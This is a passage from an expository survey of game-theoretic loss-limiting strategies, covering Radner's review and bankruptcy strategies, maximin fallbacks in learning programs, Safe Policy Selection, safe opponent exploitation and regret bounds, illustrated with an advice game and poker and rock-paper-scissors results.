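| 16 | 16 | −22 | 1.2% | 0.76% |
| 24 | 24 | −30 | 0.14% | 0.08% |

Each increase of 8 in the loss limit cuts the probability of a false alarm to about a tenth of what it was. In a short game, a low limit may still be better because a false alarm reduces the payoff in fewer later rounds.

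### Review strategies in repeated contracts

Economists arrived at similar rules while studying employment. An owner hires a manager but can't see how hard the manager works, so a lazy manager can blame poor results on bad luck. If they deal only once, a fixed wage gives the manager no reason to work hard. Pay that depends on results does, but it exposes a risk-averse manager to luck. The equilibrium usually leaves both worse off than an agreement they could trust each other to keep.

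Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, showed that repetition can remove most of this inefficiency. If the relationship lasts long enough, the two sides can come close to an efficient agreement with strategies that neither could improve on by more than a small amount.

Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, extended the idea to relationships with no fixed end, in which both sides value future payoffs less than present ones. Each period ends in success or failure. Let *a* be the probability of success if the manager works as hard as agreed. The owner's review strategy has three steps:

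1. For *R* periods, the owner pays a fixed wage whatever the results.
2. The owner then counts the successes. The manager passes the review with at least *Ra* − *B* of them, where *B* is a margin for bad luck, and a new review period begins.
3. If the manager fails, both sides act for *M* periods as they would in a one-off relationship. Then a new review period begins.

The margin has to be wide enough to protect an honest manager but too narrow to hide much slacking. Radner sets it at *B* = β*R*^ρ, where β is positive and ρ is between 1/2 and 1. The effect of luck on the number of successes grows roughly with the square root of *R*, so the margin outgrows it. But the margin grows more slowly than *R*, so the share of periods in which the manager can slack shrinks. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability,

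chance that an honest manager fails ≤ *Ra*(1 − *a*) / *B*²

Suppose *a* is 0.95, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.75. With 100 periods between reviews, the margin is about 16 successes, and an honest manager fails at most 1.9% of the time. With 10,000 periods, the margin is 500 successes, only 5% of the periods, and an honest manager fails at most 0.19% of the time.

Radner proves that if both sides are patient enough, review strategies form an equilibrium in which each side gets almost its full payoff from the efficient agreement and the manager seldom fails a review. The owner benefits chiefly because the threat of a penalty gives the manager a reason to work. Such a threat would not motivate an adviser who does not care about future rounds.

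A review strategy protects the player much less than the −16 rule does against an adviser who deceives regardless of the penalty. The player waits until the end of the review period to act, and always starts again after the penalty. Suppose a player of the advice game follows everything for 20 rounds, reviews the results, and refuses everything for the next 20 rounds if they are bad. If the adviser always deceives, the player loses 160 in every cycle, or 4,000 over the 25 cycles in 1,000 rounds.

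A review strategy also gives the manager reason to slack at times, because a manager who has already met the quota or fallen too far behind to pass gains nothing from further effort before the review. Radner suggests giving the manager a share of the proceeds from successes above the quota, and making the penalty longer the further the manager falls short. The owner may be tempted to break the agreement too, for instance by ending a review period early when a manager with a good record starts to slack. To prevent this, the manager responds to any breach with a penalty phase of their own.

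Radner (1989), in *Dynamic Games in Organization Theory*, describes the version closest to the −16 rule and calls it a bankruptcy strategy. The owner sets a wage *w*, a target return *r* and a starting reserve *s*. At the end of each period *t*, the owner replaces the manager if total returns so far are below *t*(*r* + *w*) by *s* or more. It is as if the manager began with a cash reserve of *s*, added any surplus to it, paid any deficit out of it, and lost the job when it ran out. The −16 rule is the same test with a reserve of 16 and a required return of zero. Each new manager starts with a full reserve, so the limit applies to each manager separately and not to the owner's total loss.

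As with reviews, a manager with a large reserve can slack. Radner describes a continuous-time model with two levels of effort in which the manager does best to work hard when the reserve is below a critical level and to slack when it is above. In a related model, an investor who cares only about avoiding ruin does best, when capital is low, to choose the riskier of investments with the same average return. A manager about to lose the job may be tempted to gamble in the same way, which would make results near the limit a poorer guide to the manager's honesty.

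Radner also describes how he, Peter Linhart and Frank Sinden applied the idea to regulation. A regulator requires a monopoly to cut its real prices by a set percentage each year. If the firm runs out of cash, its manager loses the job, and the regulator goes back to conventional regulation until the firm has built up a new reserve. The regulator doesn't have to judge whether the manager tried hard enough, because it acts only on the firm's prices and solvency.

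More complicated rules may add little. In *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games*, Cho (1995) studied players who reduce all past results to a weighted sum and act according to whether it is above or below a single threshold. Cho concluded that, in Radner's repeated game without discounting, such strategies can virtually recover the folk theorem, the result that patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs above what each could secure alone.

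Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, asked how much review strategies gain when only the owner, or a mediator, sees the results as they come in. Secrecy makes more agreements possible, because a manager who doesn't know the results so far can't tell when it is safe to reduce effort. However, under a condition on what the results reveal about each party's behaviour, they found that patient players gain little from secrecy. With or without it, the remaining inefficiency shrinks in line with the same power of 1 − δ, where δ is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now.

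### Falling back on maximin in unfamiliar games

Computer scientists have used loss limits in programs that learn to play against unknown opponents. *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2004) sets three goals for such a program. It should earn close to the highest possible payoff against opponents who choose with the same probabilities in every round, do well against copies of itself, and earn nearly its security level against anyone else.

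Their program knows both players' payoffs. It first tests the opponent by playing a "bully" strategy, the one that would earn the program the most if the opponent played a best response to it. If the opponent's choices keep roughly the same frequencies over time, the program switches to a best response to those frequencies. Otherwise, it keeps bullying if that has been working, and if not, it plays a best response to the opponent's recent moves.

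From then on the program checks its results at regular intervals. The trigger is

average payoff < security level − ε₀

where the average runs from a set early round to the present and ε₀ is a small tolerance. If the average is too low, the program plays maximin until the next check. It goes back to its chosen strategy once the average has recovered.

A limit on the *average* lets the total loss grow with the length of the game. Suppose a player of the advice game uses this trigger with a tolerance of 0.1, checks it after every round, and would otherwise follow all advice. It loses 8 to a deceptive adviser in the first round and starts refusing advice. Refusing can't win back the loss but spreads it over more rounds, so after 80 rounds the average is back to −0.1 and the player follows advice again. It loses another 8 and refuses until round 160. Over 1,000 rounds, the adviser can deceive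 it 13 times for a total loss of 104, and the losses continue at about 0.1 a round for as long as the game lasts. A player who switched for good at −16 would never lose more than 22.

Unlike a player who has switched permanently, though, Powers and Shoham's program can recover from a false alarm. Their guarantee holds only with high probability and only in long games. The required number of rounds is proportional to (*b*/ε)³/δ, where *b* is the largest difference between payoffs in the game, ε is the shortfall they allow and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Halving ε makes the required game eight times as long.

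Powers and Shoham tested the program in a tournament against six other learning programs and four fixed strategies, including maximin. The players met in a wide range of games for 200,000 rounds each, and the results cover the last 20,000. The program earned more than any of its rivals against every opponent except itself, and against itself it came a close second. Pure maximin did poorly. These results are for the whole program, so they don't show how much the fallback contributed. Also, none of the opponents was designed to deceive and exploit the program.

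Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, used a permanent switch. Their program, M-Qubed, sees both players' moves but only its own payoffs, so it cannot tell at first whether the other player is a partner or a rival. It estimates from experience how much each action will earn in the long run. The estimates start at the highest possible value, which leads the program to try risky forms of cooperation before giving up on them. Its loss after *t* rounds is

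max(0, *t* × [security level − average payoff])

If M-Qubed's losses reach a set limit, it plays maximin in every later round. Before then, it usually plays the action with the highest estimated payoff, but it can temporarily switch to maximin when no action seems likely to earn more.

Crandall and Goodrich prove a version of the basic bound. They scale payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so one round can cost at most the security level *v*. After *t* rounds, the program's expected average payoff is at least

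*v* − (*L* + *v*)/*t*

The shortfall vanishes as the game goes on, unlike that of a program with a fixed tolerance on its average.

In a test of this, M-Qubed played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always knew the probabilities M-Qubed was about to use. A win scored 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so the security level was 0.5. M-Qubed scored almost nothing at first but reached an average of 0.5 per round after about 3,500 rounds. A version that could not play maximin kept losing throughout the 10,000-round test.

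The recovery took so long because Crandall and Goodrich had set a high limit to leave time for learning. Their formula gives a limit of 675 to 1,350 for rock-paper-scissors, 200 to 400 for games in which each player has two actions, and 3,125 to 6,250 for games in which each has five.

M-Qubed then competed in tournaments with 16 other learning programs. Across 12 well-known games of 300,000 rounds each, it had the highest average payoff, 0.616, ahead of 0.600 for the runner-up. It did particularly well in games that reward risky cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Its worst results came in games where a player can profit by insisting on its preferred outcome.

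A high limit did badly in a second kind of tournament, in which programs that earned more became more common in the next generation and those that earned less died out. In random games where the two players' payoffs added up to the same amount, M-Qubed spread at first by exploiting weak programs. Once these were gone, it mostly met opponents it could not exploit, and it lost a small amount to them in each game before its play settled. Even a loss of 6,250 over 300,000 rounds is only about 0.02 a round, but M-Qubed had almost disappeared after 1,000 generations. Crandall and Goodrich conclude that a lower limit would have been better in these games, and that a high one is usually better when the players can gain from cooperating.

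A low limit is also risky, because a run of unlucky experiments early in the game can lock M-Qubed into maximin before it has found a better strategy. This equivalent of a false alarm can happen even against an opponent who never changes its behaviour.

Removing maximin from M-Qubed halved its average share of the population in these competitive games. Crandall and Goodrich had expected a bigger effect, but the other learning programs could seldom exploit the weakened version as the all-knowing opponent had. A fallback is therefore most useful against an opponent who can predict the player, as a skilled deceiver might.

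Threshold switching is less reliable in short games of chance. A contributor to an online discussion proposed it for a classroom contest of three-card poker, played in matches of 50 hands. The player would begin by betting very aggressively and change to the Nash equilibrium strategy once it was a certain number of chips behind. The contributor did not specify that number or report any results.

In this game, each player puts in one chip before the cards are dealt and can bet one more, so a player can lose at most two chips per hand. A player who switches when 10 chips behind will therefore be at most 11 behind at that point. From then on, equilibrium play breaks even on average because the players take turns going first. However, luck can account for much of a 10-chip deficit. Even if every hand were an even bet for a single chip, a player would fall 10 behind at some point in 50 hands about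 16% of the time, and the chance is higher when some hands are played for two chips.

### When the bound fails

The basic bound is the limit plus the largest possible loss in one round, so it offers little protection if a single loss can be ruinous. If one deception in the advice game could reduce the player's total by 1,000 instead of 8, the player would still switch at −16, but its total could fall from −14 to −1,014 in a single round. An adviser who knows which rounds have the highest stakes can save its first deception for one of them. To keep the bound useful, the player has to limit its stake in each round as well as its total loss.

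Delays also weaken the bound. If the player learns the result of each round *k* rounds late, it may follow *k* more deceptive recommendations before it finds out that it should have stopped. The bound becomes

total loss < *L* + (*k* + 1)*l*

If the player sees its losses ten rounds late, the worst possible total in the advice game falls from −22 to −102. If it never sees them, it never switches. In the zero-sum experiment by Alon and colleagues, the players learned their payoffs only after the last round, so any loss limit would have been useless. A deceiver who controls the player's accounts can also prevent the switch by reporting false gains, as fraudulent investment managers do.

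The loss-limiting strategy may itself lose money, as refusal does if its payoff is really −3. If that loss is unavoidable, the player should measure its results against the true security level of −3 a round. If another strategy could avoid the loss, the player has chosen the wrong fallback.

Finally, the safe position may no longer exist when the player switches. In the basic advice game, refusing has a payoff of 0 no matter what happened earlier. But if a company dismisses its own analysts on a consultant's advice, it will still lack analysts after it stops listening to the consultant. Suppose each deception also lowers the payoff for refusing by 1 in every later round. After two deceptions, the company's total is −16 and it begins to refuse, with a payoff of −2 a round. Over the remaining 98 rounds it loses another 196, for a total of −212.

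The company would have done better to count the damage to its position as part of its losses. At each point it can add its payoffs so far to the most it can still guarantee from the rest of the game. The first deception lowers this sum by 107, 8 at once and 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, so the company should switch immediately. The bound holds again if the player uses this measure, but *l* is now the most that the sum can fall in one round, which may be very large.

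King, Fern and Hostetler (2013), in *On Adversarial Policy Switching with Experiments in Real-time Strategy Games*, showed that careless switching can be arbitrarily bad in Markov games, in which the players' actions change the situation they face next. They studied a player who has a few ready-made policies and at every step switches to the one with the best worst case from that point on. This player has no loss limit, but a player who switches after a set loss could make the same mistake.

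In their example, the player has policies A and B, and the opponent has X and Y. The first step pays nothing but determines the payoffs in the second. If each side keeps to one policy throughout, A earns the player 1 whichever policy the opponent has, and B earns 0, so the player starts with A. If the opponent started with X, the player's payoffs in the second step are as follows, using 100 for a constant that can be as large as one likes:

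| | Opponent keeps X | Opponent changes to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player keeps A | 1 | −101 |
| Player changes to B | −100 | −100 |

The worst case for A is now −101 and the worst case for B is −100, so the player changes to B and loses 100. If the player had kept A and the opponent had kept X, the player would have gained 1. The same happens if the opponent started with Y. The player chose A assuming that both sides would keep their policies, then dropped that assumption halfway through.

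King and colleagues correct this by having the player remember the worst case it expected when it chose its current policy, and switch only to a policy with a better one. In the example, the player expected at least 1 from A, and B's worst case is −100, so it keeps A. They prove that this player's worst case is never worse than that of the best single policy, or at most 2δ worse if its estimates can be wrong by δ. The guarantee covers only opponents who keep to one of the policies the player has considered. If the opponent changed from X to Y, the player would lose 101.

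They tested both methods in Wargus, a free strategy game in which players build armies and attack each other's bases. A simulator estimated how each of nine policies would fare against the others. When the games were also played in the simulator, which made the estimates exact, both switching methods had much better worst-case results than the best single policy. In the real game the estimates were approximate, and the corrected method's worst-case score was below that of the best single policy on both maps. The differences in score had little effect on how often each method won. A player who plans to fall back on a safe strategy therefore needs a good estimate of how safe that strategy will be from the position where the switch happens.

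## Switching once or adjusting the risk after every round

A player using the −16 rule never follows advice after the switch, so if the switch was a false alarm, it misses every later gain. The player could instead adjust its loss allowance after each round, risking more after gains and less after losses.

### Safe Policy Selection

McCracken and Bowling call their version of this idea Safe Policy Selection. In round *t* the player has a loss allowance ε(*t*), and it plays the ε(*t*)-safe strategy that does best on its beliefs. It then sees what the other party did and updates the allowance:

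ε(*t* + 1) = ε(*t*) + *f*(*t* + 1) + *u*(*t*) − *v*

Here *v* is the security level, and *u*(*t*) is the expected payoff of the player's strategy against the other party's actual move. If the player randomised, *u*(*t*) averages over the player's possible choices, so the random outcome does not affect the allowance. The term *f*(*t*) is a small positive amount that the player is willing to risk in round *t* whatever its results so far. It must shrink so that its average over the game tends to zero. The first allowance is *f*(1).

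The player's total expected loss cannot exceed the sum of *f*. Its strategy in round *t* is ε(*t*)-safe, so *u*(*t*) is at least *v* − ε(*t*), and the update then makes ε(*t* + 1) at least *f*(*t* + 1). Adding up the updates over *T* rounds gives

ε(*T* + 1) = [*f*(1) + … + *f*(*T* + 1)] + [*u*(1) + … + *u*(*T*)] − *Tv*

Since the left side is at least *f*(*T* + 1),

*Tv* − [*u*(1) + … + *u*(*T*)] ≤ *f*(1) + … + *f*(*T*)

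The left side is now the amount by which the player's expected total falls short of what maximin guarantees. The bound holds after any number of rounds, even if the other party knows the rule.

McCracken and Bowling set *f*(*t*) to β/*t*, where β is the gap between the security level and the worst payoff in the game. In rock-paper-scissors β is 1, so a player's expected total loss over 1,000 games is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5 points.

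In the advice game, β is 8. Suppose the player always learns whether the advice was honest, even after refusing it, and never revises its estimate that 5% of the advice is deceptive. Its first allowance is 8, so it follows the first recommendation. If the adviser always deceives, the allowance falls to 4, then 2.67, then 2. The player follows the second recommendation with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on.

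| Average total | −16 rule | Safe Policy Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser who errs 5% of the time, 100 rounds | About 149 | About 149.9 |
| The same adviser, 1,000 rounds | About 1,489 | About 1,499.9 |
| Adviser who always deceives, 100 rounds | −16 | −41.5 |
| The same adviser, 1,000 rounds | −16 | −59.9 |

Safe Policy Selection loses more to a constant deceiver but gives up almost nothing when an honest adviser makes mistakes. If the first recommendation is an honest error and the next two are good, the player follows the adviser half the time in the second round, 96% of the time in the third, and always in the fourth. The −16 rule has the stronger guarantee, because the player can never lose more than 22. The bound for Safe Policy Selection applies only to averages, and the player's loss to the constant deceiver over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of about 15.

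The sum of 8/*t* grows without limit, though slowly. If the player uses 8/*t*² instead, its expected loss never exceeds 13.2, but it takes longer to trust the advice again. If a deceiver has used up the allowance by round 50, a player using 8/*t* needs 11 honest recommendations in a row before it follows all the advice again, while a player using 8/*t*² needs nearly 30.

### The rock-paper-scissors tournament

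McCracken and Bowling tested Safe Policy Selection on the 24 programs in the rock-paper-scissors tournament that tried to predict their opponents. In each test, they modified one of the 24 to use it and left all the other entrants, including the maximin player, unchanged. They had every pair play 1,000 games and averaged the scores over 50 tournaments.

Fifteen of the 24 programs improved significantly. Four scored slightly lower, but none of those drops was significant. All 24 finished with a positive total, including five that had lost points overall without the method.

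| Program | Original rank | Original score | With Safe Policy Selection | With Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder | 1 | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| RussRocker4 | 11 | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| ZQ Bot | 21 | −260 | 1,742 | 1,127 |
| Peterbot | 25 | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

Most of the improvement came from matches that a program had been losing. RussRocker4 had lost to Iocaine Powder by 519 points on average, and with Safe Policy Selection it lost by 14. In matches that programs were already winning, the method reduced their margin by an average of 4.5 points. The exceptions were two programs that had been beating Peterbot comfortably. One of them, Knucklehead, won by only 279 points instead of 803.

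Hedge, in the last column, is an older method that shifts weight towards whichever of several strategies has earned more. McCracken and Bowling let it choose between each program's prediction and random play. Hedge guarantees a total close to the better strategy's, whereas Safe Policy Selection has no proven guarantee of doing nearly as well as the prediction. But the shortfall Hedge allows grows with the square root of the number of games, much faster than the 7.5 points above. In the tournament, Hedge significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger programs.

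These results are good evidence that a player can limit its losses without giving up much of what its predictions earn. They are weaker evidence about deception, because none of the programs was designed to build up an opponent's allowance and then exploit it. Safe Policy Selection also can't turn a poor predictor into a good one. Peterbot stopped losing, but it still earned only about one-fortieth as much as Iocaine Powder.

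### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Maximin would, on average, have avoided even this 7.5-point loss. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) object that Safe Policy Selection brings the player's average up to the security level only in an endless game, so the player can still finish a finite game below it.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that a player in a two-player zero-sum game can exploit an opponent without putting the security level at risk. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible. As Jeary and Turrini explain, the method relies on "gifts". An opponent makes a gift when it plays a strategy against which some maximin strategy would win more than the security level. The player keeps a running total of what it has won from gifts and risks no more than that total.

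In the version closest to Safe Policy Selection, the update is the same except that *f* is zero:

*k*(*t* + 1) = *k*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) − *v*

The total *k* starts at zero and serves as the loss allowance. By the earlier proof, the expected total payoff after *T* rounds is then at least *Tv*, the same guarantee as maximin.

For an example, take matching pennies and give the opponent a third option, which is to pay the player 1 instead of showing a coin. The security level is still 0. Suppose the opponent pays once, and the player then believes that it will show heads:

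| Round | Allowance | Player | Opponent | Player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Tosses a fair coin | Pays 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Shows heads | Shows heads | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | Shows heads | Shows tails | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | Shows heads | Shows tails | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | Tosses a fair coin | Shows tails | 0 |

The opponent wins back its gift and the loss that followed, but it can't push the player's expected total below zero. If the opponent had kept showing heads, the player would have won 1 in every round from the second onwards.

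In a more cautious version, the player keeps to an equilibrium strategy until its accumulated gifts cover the full worst-case loss of its best response, and then plays that best response. With an allowance of 0.5 in the example, this player would keep tossing the coin, while a player using the first version would show heads 75% of the time.

Both versions work only if the opponent makes gifts. In ordinary matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the maximin strategy earns 0 whatever the opponent does, so the allowance never rises above zero. The same happens in the advice game, where a player who refuses advice earns 0 whether the advice is honest or deceptive. In these games the player can profit from its beliefs only by risking an overall loss, which *f* is meant to allow.

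In card games, the player sees only part of the opponent's strategy, so it also has to estimate how much the opponent gave away. It assumes the least generous strategy consistent with the cards and actions it saw, so the allowance may be smaller than the true gift but never larger.

Jeary and Turrini extend the method to games too large to solve exactly. Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so even the best programs play only an approximate equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini replace the security level with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy, and count a gift whenever the player does better than that.

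Suppose a player of matching pennies can do no better than show heads 55% of the time, which gives it a worst-case payoff of −0.1. If the opponent shows heads, the player earns 0.1, which is 0.2 above its worst case, so it adds 0.2 to its allowance. It can now exploit opponents in a game without true gifts, but its guarantee is weaker, because it may lose 10 points on average over 100 rounds. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) uses a similar standard, under which exploiting an opponent must not make the player more exploitable.

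### Starting safe and waiting for evidence

With Safe Policy Selection, the player may act fully on its belief in the first round. A more suspicious player could start with maximin and act on its predictions only after the opponent has shown a weakness. This strategy reverses the −16 rule by switching from safety to trust.

Ganzfried and Sandholm describe an early method of this kind in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*. The player starts by assuming that the opponent follows an equilibrium strategy, corrects this model as it observes the opponent's actions, and plays a best response to the corrected model. The method played an approximate equilibrium for a set number of hands before it began to exploit the opponent. It won significantly more than equilibrium play against weak poker programs, but it does not limit the player's loss once exploitation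 begins.

*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) adds a statistical test before the switch. The player exploits the opponent only if the test rejects the hypothesis that the opponent is playing the equilibrium strategy. The test compares how often the opponent chose each action with the equilibrium frequencies, and it checks the order of the choices for patterns. The second check is needed because an opponent who plays rock, paper, scissors in a fixed cycle matches the equilibrium frequencies but is predictable.

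Ganzfried applied the test to 500 people who had each played 50 games of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. It rejected random play for 195 of them. For 168 of these, only the order of their choices showed a departure from randomness, and for 17, only the frequencies did.

The other 305 may not have been playing at random, because 50 games are too few to reveal a small bias. Someone who plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each would pass the frequency test about nine times out of ten. Always playing paper against that person would earn 0.1 a game, but a player who waits for proof of bias would usually miss this gain.

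In 2011 Wang and colleagues proposed a more gradual approach in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*. The player keeps a set of strategies that very probably contains the opponent's real one, and chooses its own strategy to do well against the whole set. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies has shown heads 60% of the time. After 25 rounds, a 95% confidence interval for the true frequency is about 41% to 79%, which includes 50%, so the player should still toss a fair coin. After 400 rounds the interval is about 55% to 65%, and a player who always shows heads can expect to win at least 0.1 a round.

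The payoff stays above the security level with high probability, as long as the opponent's future play resembles its past play. A deceiver can change its play at any time. Safe Policy Selection and the gift method do not require the opponent to be consistent, because they limit the player's loss even when its model of the opponent is completely wrong.

Starting with a safe strategy also works only if the player can learn while using it. A player who chooses randomly in rock-paper-scissors still sees every move the opponent makes, but someone who refuses a stranger's investment tip may never find out whether it was good.

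### Limiting the loss to a constant

Learning theorists have asked whether a player can keep its total loss below a fixed amount in a game of any length and still do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy. The answer depends on what the player sees after each round.

The answer is yes if the player sees what every action would have earned. One method is phased aggression, which Even-Dar and colleagues published in 2008. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works and builds on it. The player combines a safe strategy with the recommendations of a learning program. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the program's total always stays within some amount *R* of the best fixed strategy's. For known programs, *R* grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

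1. The player starts by following the learning program with probability α = 1/*R* and plays the safe strategy otherwise.
2. It continues until the safe strategy has fallen more than 2*R* behind the best fixed strategy.
3. It then doubles α, up to a maximum of 1, restarts the learning program and begins a new phase.

During any phase, the learning program falls at most *R* behind the safe strategy, so the player falls at most α*R* behind. This limit is 1 in the first phase, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. At the end of a phase, the safe strategy is more than 2*R* behind the best strategy and the learning program is at most *R* behind it, so the program has beaten the safe strategy by more than *R* and the player has gained more than α*R* on it. A player who has completed three phases is at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 ahead and can lose at most 8 in the fourth. The player's expected loss relative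 to the safe strategy is never more than 1.

Payoffs in the advice game span 10 points, so a loss of 1 on this scale is 10 points, which is less than the −16 rule may lose. But over 1,000 rounds *R* can be about 20, so the player at first follows the program's advice only 5% of the time. If the adviser is honest and errs 5% of the time, each phase lasts about 267 rounds, and the player collects at most about 260 of the 1,500 points available. Over 100,000 rounds, the same method can collect about 82% of the available points.

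### When the player sees only its own payoff

Phased aggression and Safe Policy Selection both require the player to learn what the advice was worth even after refusing it. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) studies problems in which players see only the payoff of the action they chose. These are called "bandit" problems, after slot machines.

Let *B* be the largest regret that a player with *K* actions can have relative to one favoured action over *n* rounds. Lattimore proved that for some other action, the player's worst-case regret is then at least of the order of

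*nK*/*B*

Ignoring constant factors, a player with two actions and 10,000 rounds can keep its regret relative to each action to about 100. Cutting its regret relative to one action to 10 raises the other regret to about 1,000. Cutting it to 1 raises the other to about 10,000, so the player may miss nearly everything the second action could have earned. Lattimore calls the results "elegant, but disappointing". They also hold when an adversary chooses the payoffs.

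The −16 rule never loses more than 22 relative to refusing, so its regret relative to following must grow in proportion to the length of the game. This has little effect with an honest adviser who errs 5% of the time, because false alarms are rare. If the adviser errs 15% of the time, following still earns 0.5 a round on average, but the chance of a false alarm rises to about 30%. After a false alarm, the player never sees the evidence that would change its mind, so on average it misses about 30% of the possible gain, however long the game lasts.

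The theorem depends on the payoffs being noisy. If an adviser were either always honest or always deceptive, the player could tell which by following a single recommendation.

Müller and colleagues found that the player can avoid the trade-off if its safe strategy chooses every action with at least some probability δ. The player then tries all its actions while playing safely, so it can estimate what each would have earned. After each round, it divides the observed payoff by the probability of choosing the action it took, and records zero for every other action. This makes the estimates right on average. If it plays rock a third of the time, for instance, it multiplies each payoff from rock by three.

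With these estimates in place of full information, phased aggression still limits the expected loss relative to the safe strategy to 1. Over *T* rounds, the player's shortfall against the best fixed strategy is at most proportional to √*T*/δ, up to logarithmic factors. Müller and colleagues also prove that any player who limits the loss to a constant may fall short by order √(*T*/δ). A small δ therefore increases the possible shortfall for any such player, although a better method than theirs may exist.

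Random play in rock-paper-scissors meets the condition with δ at 1/3, but refusing all advice doesn't, because the player never follows any. When the safe strategy never uses some actions, Müller and colleagues suggest applying the method only to the actions it does use. In the advice game, the only such action is refusing. The player could instead treat following 1% of the advice as its safe strategy, but against an adviser who always deceives, this loses 0.08 a round, or 80 over 1,000 rounds.

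Müller and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, which uses three cards and an initial bet of one dollar. They compared it with maximin and with an ordinary learning program over 1,000 rounds. Maximin and the new method both won money from the ordinary learner, and neither lost money to the other.

They then tried all three against opponents with fixed weaknesses. Maximin won nothing from an opponent who always bluffed with the lowest card. The ordinary learner lost money at first, then began to win. The new method earned about as much as maximin early on and later won at nearly the learner's rate. Against an opponent who chose at random in a fifth of the rounds, the new method did only slightly better than maximin.

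### Computing the worst case before playing

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) describe a program that computes the exact worst-case loss of each new strategy before using it and rejects any strategy whose loss exceeds a budget. A mistaken model of the opponent can then reduce the program's winnings, but it can't raise the worst-case loss above the budget.

The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action. It treats an action's frequency as a weakness only when the whole confidence interval is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals are wide enough that, even when the program checks them after every hand, it has at most a 5% chance of ever finding a false weakness in an opponent who doesn't change strategy. The program then computes restricted responses to the weaknesses,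 giving its model of the opponent various weights, and searches the whole game for the opponent's best reply to each response. This search takes a few milliseconds in the smallest game.

The main test used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Li and Huang ran the program against 24 flawed opponents for 800 hands at a time. They compared it with a player who switched only once, from equilibrium play to a full best response, after trial bets showed a profit. A third player used the same model as the new program but tossed a coin to choose between its best response and the equilibrium strategy.

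| Method | Average gain per hand late in the match | Highest worst-case loss per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Switch once after proof of profit | 0.034 | Not computed |
| Coin toss between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Certified responses | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The certified program earned six times as much as the player that could switch only once. That player lost money overall to three opponents because it kept making trial bets without finding enough proof to switch. The coin-tossing player earned slightly more than the certified program, but it could have lost almost 14 times the budget to an opponent who knew its strategy.

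Li and Huang also tested an opponent who showed a strong weakness, then switched to the best reply once the program began to exploit it. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 without a budget. In audits covering 36,000 hands of three games, its expected loss never exceeded the amount it had calculated, apart from rounding error.

However, the budget is the same for every hand. Under Safe Policy Selection the amount at risk would shrink after each loss, but here a strong opponent could in principle win 0.15 chips a hand throughout the match. The method also needs a game small enough to search completely.

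Its bigger weakness in the tests was that it learned slowly. To confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the program needs about 1,000 observations, but in 800 hands it sees each kind of situation only tens of times. Of 12 opponents with slight weaknesses throughout their play, it exploited one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders that a best response could exploit for at least 1.3 chips a hand, but the program won nothing from them in 800 hands because the relevant situation came up too rarely.

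A player could learn faster by making trial moves, but these carry their own risks. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same kind of floor to them. Every strategy the player uses, including ones meant only to gather information, must have a worst-case expected payoff within a set amount of what the player's original strategy guarantees.

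### What remains open outside zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game where the player sees every move, these results largely settle the dispute over switching. The player can adjust how much it risks after each round and still keep its total expected loss small, so it doesn't have to stop trusting for good after a set loss. A player that sees only its own payoffs can also do this if its safe strategy tries every action. Otherwise it has to accept either a loss that grows with the length of the game or a risk of missing much of the possible gain.

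The bound for Safe Policy Selection also holds in general-sum games, since the proof uses only the player's own payoffs. But in these games the other party may have a reason to build up the player's allowance. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who gives away 120 points and then wins them back makes no profit. Suppose instead that an adviser earns a commission of 1 whenever the player follows its advice, and another 8 for each deception. It can give 60 honest recommendations and then deceive the player 15 times. The player ends up back at zero, as the guarantee allows, while the adviser has made 195.

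The security level may also be a poor target when both sides could gain from cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma used by Villin and colleagues, the security level is 1, and defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating in any single round. A player who picks the best strategy for each round will therefore always defect. If its partner copies its last move, the player gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, while steady cooperation would have given it 4 each round. The player has still met its guarantee and has no regret relative to any fixed strategy, because regret is calculated as if the partner would have made the same moves regardless of what the player did.

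Damer and Gini compared several methods over 100 rounds of their five-move version of rock-paper-scissors. Safe Policy Selection earned only about the security level against a self-interested opponent who knew its strategy. Methods designed for a self-interested opponent earned more after 10 to 20 rounds. Another opponent watched for 50 rounds before it began to exploit the player. By then the player had built up such a large allowance that the cap no longer restrained it, and its play didn't improve until its prediction adjusted to the opponent's new behavior.

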